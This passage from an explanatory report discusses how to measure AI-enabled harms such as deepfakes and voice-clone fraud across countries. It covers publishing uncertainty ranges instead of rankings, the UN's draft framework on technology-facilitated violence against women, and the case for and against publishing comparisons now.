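Finally, the programme would publish ranges instead of a ranking. Suppose that 3 per cent of people in country A report a harm, 2.4 per cent in B and 1 per cent in C. Suppose also that the checks indicate that 40 to 80 per cent of people harmed in each country disclose it. If false reports are negligible, the true rates are 3.75 to 7.5 per cent in A, 3 to 6 per cent in B and 1.25 to 2.5 per cent in C. The harm is therefore less common in C than in A or B. A ranking would put A above B, but their ranges overlap, so the data do not show which has the higher rate.

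### The UN's statistical framework

The closest thing to such a programme is a United Nations effort to measure technology-facilitated violence against women. In 2024 the UN Statistical Commission, which brings together the heads of national statistical offices, asked UN Women, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Population Fund to propose internationally comparable measures. Rafin presented a nine-step roadmap in September 2025. It starts with collecting existing national practices, continues through background papers, an expert group and consultations, and finishes with a pilot and formal endorsement. The timeline ends in 2028. The WHO was also updating its questionnaire on violence against women and testing new questions through cognitive interviews and pilots.

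By March 2026 the main decisions had not been made. The United Nations' *Progress towards a statistical framework for measuring technology-facilitated violence against women* (2026), the agenda for a meeting alongside the Commission's annual session, listed as topics what the indicators should be, which gaps in the definition made countries' data hard to compare, and how adding the new questions would affect existing time series on other forms of violence. The organisers hoped for recommendations on how to test the framework in practice. A country planning a survey for 2027 will therefore probably have to write its questions without an agreed standard.

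Even when finished, the framework will cover only part of AI-enabled harm. It leaves out scams that target the general public and men who appear in fake sexual videos, although men were more likely than women to report such videos in the ten-country survey. It also counts violence involving any technology, so countries will need the follow-up question to know how much of it involves AI.

### Whether to publish now

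People who want to publish comparisons now can point out that sexual deepfakes and voice-clone fraud are spreading while the UN's framework is still a draft, and that governments will set budgets in the meantime with whatever figures they have. Without a common survey, those figures will be incident counts and police records, which are worse. Van Dijk made the same argument when the European Parliament rejected a common crime survey. Publication also exposes mistakes, since nobody would have noticed the implausible fall in Bulgaria's rate of partner violence if the two surveys had not been published. People working on AI risk also want better measurement, according to a survey of 44 of them by Mengesha and colleagues. In that survey, 90 per cent said that measures of how AI incidents are changing were needed or greatly needed, though people who agree to answer such a questionnaire are likely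 to think so.

The argument against is that readers misinterpret the figures. News reports rarely repeat the warning beside a table, and readers soon take a low rate as evidence that a country is safe. Rankings also make more open countries look worse. In the example above, the reported rate would double in the country whose government paid for the campaign, moving it up the table, while a neighbour that did nothing would look better by comparison. A minister in the first country would have a good reason to cancel either the campaign or the survey. Early figures are also hard to correct later, because changing a bad question breaks the time series.

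The objections apply strongly to country rankings and world totals, but much less to national results published with their questions, translations, response rates and uncertainty ranges. Withholding those national results would only leave readers with worse numbers. For the remaining cases, Mengesha and colleagues usefully suggest giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and publishing that fact as a finding.
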